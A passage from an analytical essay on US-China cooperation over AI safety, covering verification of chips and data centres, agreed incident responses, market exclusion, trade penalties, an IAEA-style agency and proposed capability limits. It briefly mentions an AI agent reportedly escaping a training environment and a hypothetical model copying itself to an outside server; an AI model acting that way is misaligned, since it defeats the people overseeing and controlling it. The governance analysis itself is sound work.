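| Protocols (shared definitions and good practice) | Unlikely | Very little | Little, if sensitive topics are left out | Little, though states may push their own interests |
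| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Possibly | Possibly, but others could notice | Sometimes | Yes, since it has many uses |
| Evaluation (testing models) | Only indirectly | Yes, through methods that improve performance | Yes, when testing for hacking or weapons | Depends on access to models |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols the easiest areas for cooperation. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, and work on verification rarely reveals how to build a better model. If one country designed a verification tool alone, the other would probably distrust it, so both are more likely to use a tool they develop together. A dishonest partner could still plant a backdoor that let it fake compliance, so they suggest developing the software in public and paying people who find flaws.

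Evaluation is riskier because good testers learn how to get the best performance from a model. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved results on many tasks. The instruction is useful in tests, and some reasoning models now include it by default.

These ratings are expert judgements, and the study did not investigate how much good each kind of cooperation would do. Research that is safe to share might matter little. That concern applies less to verification, because every binding agreement would depend on it. American and Chinese researchers already collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries, and in AI safety China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' most frequent partner.

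### Warning signs with agreed responses

Governments could also agree in advance on which events would worry them and how each would respond. For example, if a model copied itself to an outside server without permission, the agreement might require the developer to stop the training run and its government to tell the other within a day. Both governments would then receive a report before training resumed.

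The two governments would need a shared definition of an incident. Bucknall and colleagues add that the rules must specify how serious an incident has to be before anyone reports it, what information to share, and with whom. One of the studies Hatz reviews similarly draws on aviation and nuclear power to recommend that AI developers decide in advance which events they will report.

A promise to act if AI escapes human control suits governments that disagree about the risk. A government that thinks this will never happen loses nothing by making the promise, and a more worried government gets a commitment it could not otherwise obtain.

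The main objection is that a developer who notices a warning sign has a reason to hide it. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped a training environment, and that it did so "at a real competitive cost". A company can respond to a warning sign without a treaty, but the competitive disadvantage gives the next company a reason to call a similar escape a minor bug. Protection for employees who report incidents would help in countries where they can speak freely. Elsewhere, inspectors would need physical evidence.

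### What inspectors could see

Verification is easiest when it confirms a specific claim. An inspector might check whether a developer trained a model on a certain dataset without asking what else the developer knows. Rivals are more likely to allow this than an open-ended search.

Hardware is the most visible part of frontier AI. Belfield (2024) estimates in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that by 2030 the largest training run could need 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas the nuclear goods that governments control have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. A data centre that large would be hard to hide, or to equip without one of those few suppliers.

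Counting chips also lets inspectors work out the most training that a site could have done. Suppose each chip can do 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second. A training run of 10^26 calculations, the threshold Belfield uses for extra scrutiny, would then need about 29,000 chips for 100 days. A site with 10,000 chips would need about 290 days, even using all of them. A developer could finish sooner by combining several sites, so inspectors would need a register that covers every site.

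Inspectors could also check chips remotely. In one proposal that Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that does not respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the computation. If a company had diverted 5% of its registered chips to such a run, puzzles sent to 60 randomly chosen chips would have about a 95% chance of reaching at least one diverted chip.

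| | What inspectors could confirm | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Number made, buyer and location, with a good register | Smuggled chips and unregistered production |
| Data centres | Size, power use and declared equipment | The purpose of the work |
| Training | The most calculations that the chips could have done | Better methods that need fewer calculations |
| Finished model | Results on agreed tests | Stolen copies and untested behaviour |

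Hatz notes that chips are harder to find than uranium because they are not radioactive. Nuclear weapons also have no equivalent to a developer releasing a model's weights for anyone to copy. But one study in her review concludes that AI verification could become no harder than the nuclear inspections that succeeded, if governments focus on hardware and develop the methods early. That seems plausible for large training runs, but much less so for a small team improving an existing model.

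### Market access in return for verified safety

A group of countries could refuse to buy AI services that fail its safety requirements. Catalini and colleagues want democracies to form such a coalition and keep uncertified AI agents out of their markets. They consider export controls a temporary measure because better methods keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous model needs. Under market exclusion, developers would instead have to meet the safety requirements to earn money in the coalition's markets.

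Providers would supply cryptographic receipts showing which version of a model answered a request, along with records that nobody can alter. A buyer in Germany could then confirm that a provider in China or California was running the version that passed the tests. But the receipts would not show whether the tests were adequate or whether the developer was keeping a more dangerous model in-house.

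A rival developer would join to reach the coalition's customers. The strongest objection is that the coalition would have the most influence over companies that want to sell openly and the least over military projects and models with freely available weights. Membership would also be a problem, because Beijing would see a coalition that included the United States as another attempt at containment. If the United States stayed out, the coalition would mostly be excluding or certifying American products, and Washington might respond with tariffs.

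### Should trade enforce safety?

The best argument for keeping safety agreements separate from trade agreements is that two governments need emergency contact most when their relations are worst. Cold War history offers some support. The Trade Act of 1974 denied normal tariff rates to communist countries that restricted emigration. The Soviet Union responded by cancelling a trade agreement in January 1975, but the arms control talks continued and led to another treaty in 1979. If the missile limits had been part of the trade agreement, they might have ended too.

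The argument for linking trade to AI safety is that talks alone leave each side with a reason to race. In the earlier payoff example, a penalty only for racing made restraint worthwhile even when trust was low. Trade restrictions are one of the few large penalties governments can impose on each other without violence.

Research on climate clubs tests this idea. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus modelled a club whose members set a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all goods from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and tried tariffs of up to 10%. With no tariff, no region joined. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly all of them, but at $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff did not bring them all in.

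Small penalties can therefore secure minor concessions but may fail to secure major ones. A country that sells $1 trillion of goods a year to club members would pay at most $30 billion a year under a 3% tariff. That could persuade it to accept incident reporting or outside tests. But a government that expects the first country with AGI to dominate the rest would probably pay the $30 billion and keep racing to build it.

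Nordhaus also assumed that non-members would not retaliate, and wanted a change in trade law to forbid it. That assumption now looks optimistic. The EU charges importers for the carbon emitted in making some goods, and at Turnberry it had to promise to address American concerns about the charge. A penalty also needs clear terms for lifting it. Some Chinese goods could soon face total US tariffs of 45% for reasons unrelated to AI, so Beijing would have little reason to believe that a safety promise would lower those tariffs.

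Emergency contacts and incident reports should probably stay outside trade bargaining, because they require little from either side and benefit both in a crisis. Penalties make more sense for binding limits, provided that their conditions concern only AI and they end automatically when a country complies. Restricting access to chips or AI markets fits these requirements better than a tariff on furniture.

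### An inspection agency and a chip treaty

Belfield would give countries access to advanced chips in return for accepting inspection. He proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes and helps countries use nuclear technology. The AI agency would likewise share the benefits of AI, set safeguards and check that countries enforce them. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would then bar exports of the most advanced chips to any country whose rules the agency had not certified.

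The checks would start within each country, with companies notifying their government before a frontier training run and reporting on their largest data centres. Companies might later need a regulator's approval before a run. The agency could grow out of the existing testing network and eventually try its own inspections. For the chip agreement, governments would give every advanced chip a unique identity, track who holds it and carry out random audits. Belfield expects this to take years or decades, as it did for nuclear energy.

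The model has attracted some Chinese interest. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written mainly by researchers at Chinese institutes, recommends learning from the IAEA's mix of inspection and technical help, and praises the World Trade Organization's binding procedure for settling disputes. But it also calls for the United Nations to be at the centre of any system and argues that export controls are shrinking the room for cooperation. Those views would be hard to reconcile with a treaty that builds on American export controls.

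The plan's biggest weakness is its reliance on chips as an incentive. Smaller countries might accept inspections to get chips they cannot make, but China is building its own supply and has shown little interest in buying Nvidia's H200. The offer would have appealed more to Beijing in 2024, when Belfield made it, and will appeal even less as Chinese chips improve. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier AI together, leaving agreements with adversaries to the project's last phase. Chinese officials would probably compare that sequence to the Baruch Plan.

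Hatz says the IAEA itself has had trouble enforcing its rules, and some scholars doubt that any agency could keep up with AI. Belfield's plan also assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more computing power, and he acknowledges that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would weaken it. A more limited treaty, in which the two powers only count and report each other's largest data centres, would be easier to start. It would give both powers experience with inspections without requiring either to certify the other's laws.

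### Limits on how capable models may become

The most demanding proposals would stop developers from building models above a certain level until they could control them. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, asked AI companies to agree on such limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how far it may exceed people. Constantin reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

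They suggest perplexity as the measure, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores being better. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure a week earlier and published the company's own scores. Those scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Pachocki also wants companies to agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims.

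OpenAI showed competitors where it stands by publishing the scores. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern. Anthropic responded on 4 December with its own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the exchange and agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight.

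But Kaplan doubts that perplexity would work as a limit by itself. Developers measure it after the first stage of training, when a model has only learned to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well, to teach it skills such as coding and solving science problems. Kaplan points out that perplexity does not depend on this second stage, so a company could stay within a perplexity cap and still make its models more capable.

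Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. It compares reasoning models whose weights are published. Among models whose first stage of training reached the same perplexity, scores on a general index of ability rose 52% as fast as they did for the best of these models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the best models normally gained 10 points a year, a cap on perplexity would still allow about 5. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading closed models. Companies under a cap would also put more effort into the later stages of training, so the real slowdown could be smaller.

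A different approach would limit the computing power that companies spend on improving AI. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that companies cannot avoid by relabelling their work and that experts can apply consistently. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield prefer to exempt some safety research and product development, so that companies can still use their remaining computers to make models safer. They would count doubtful cases as capabilities work.

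Those exemptions make sense within one country, where a regulator can demand records, but they would be hard to check between rivals. An inspector who can tell only that a chip is busy cannot distinguish a safety experiment from an attempt to build a stronger model. The inspector would have to see the research, which neither Washington nor Beijing would want to reveal. A limit on total computing power would be cruder but much easier to verify. Perplexity falls between the two in difficulty, because an inspector would need access to the unfinished model and to texts that the developer had not seen.

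OpenAI argues that shared limits would keep careful companies from falling behind. Its leaders did not say where to set the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to violators. American companies could settle those questions among themselves or ask Congress to, but they would still worry about Chinese developers. Beijing might accept a limit slightly above the best American model, since Chinese companies could keep improving while the Americans had to stop. Washington would object for the same reason, unless it believed the next model was too dangerous for anyone to build.
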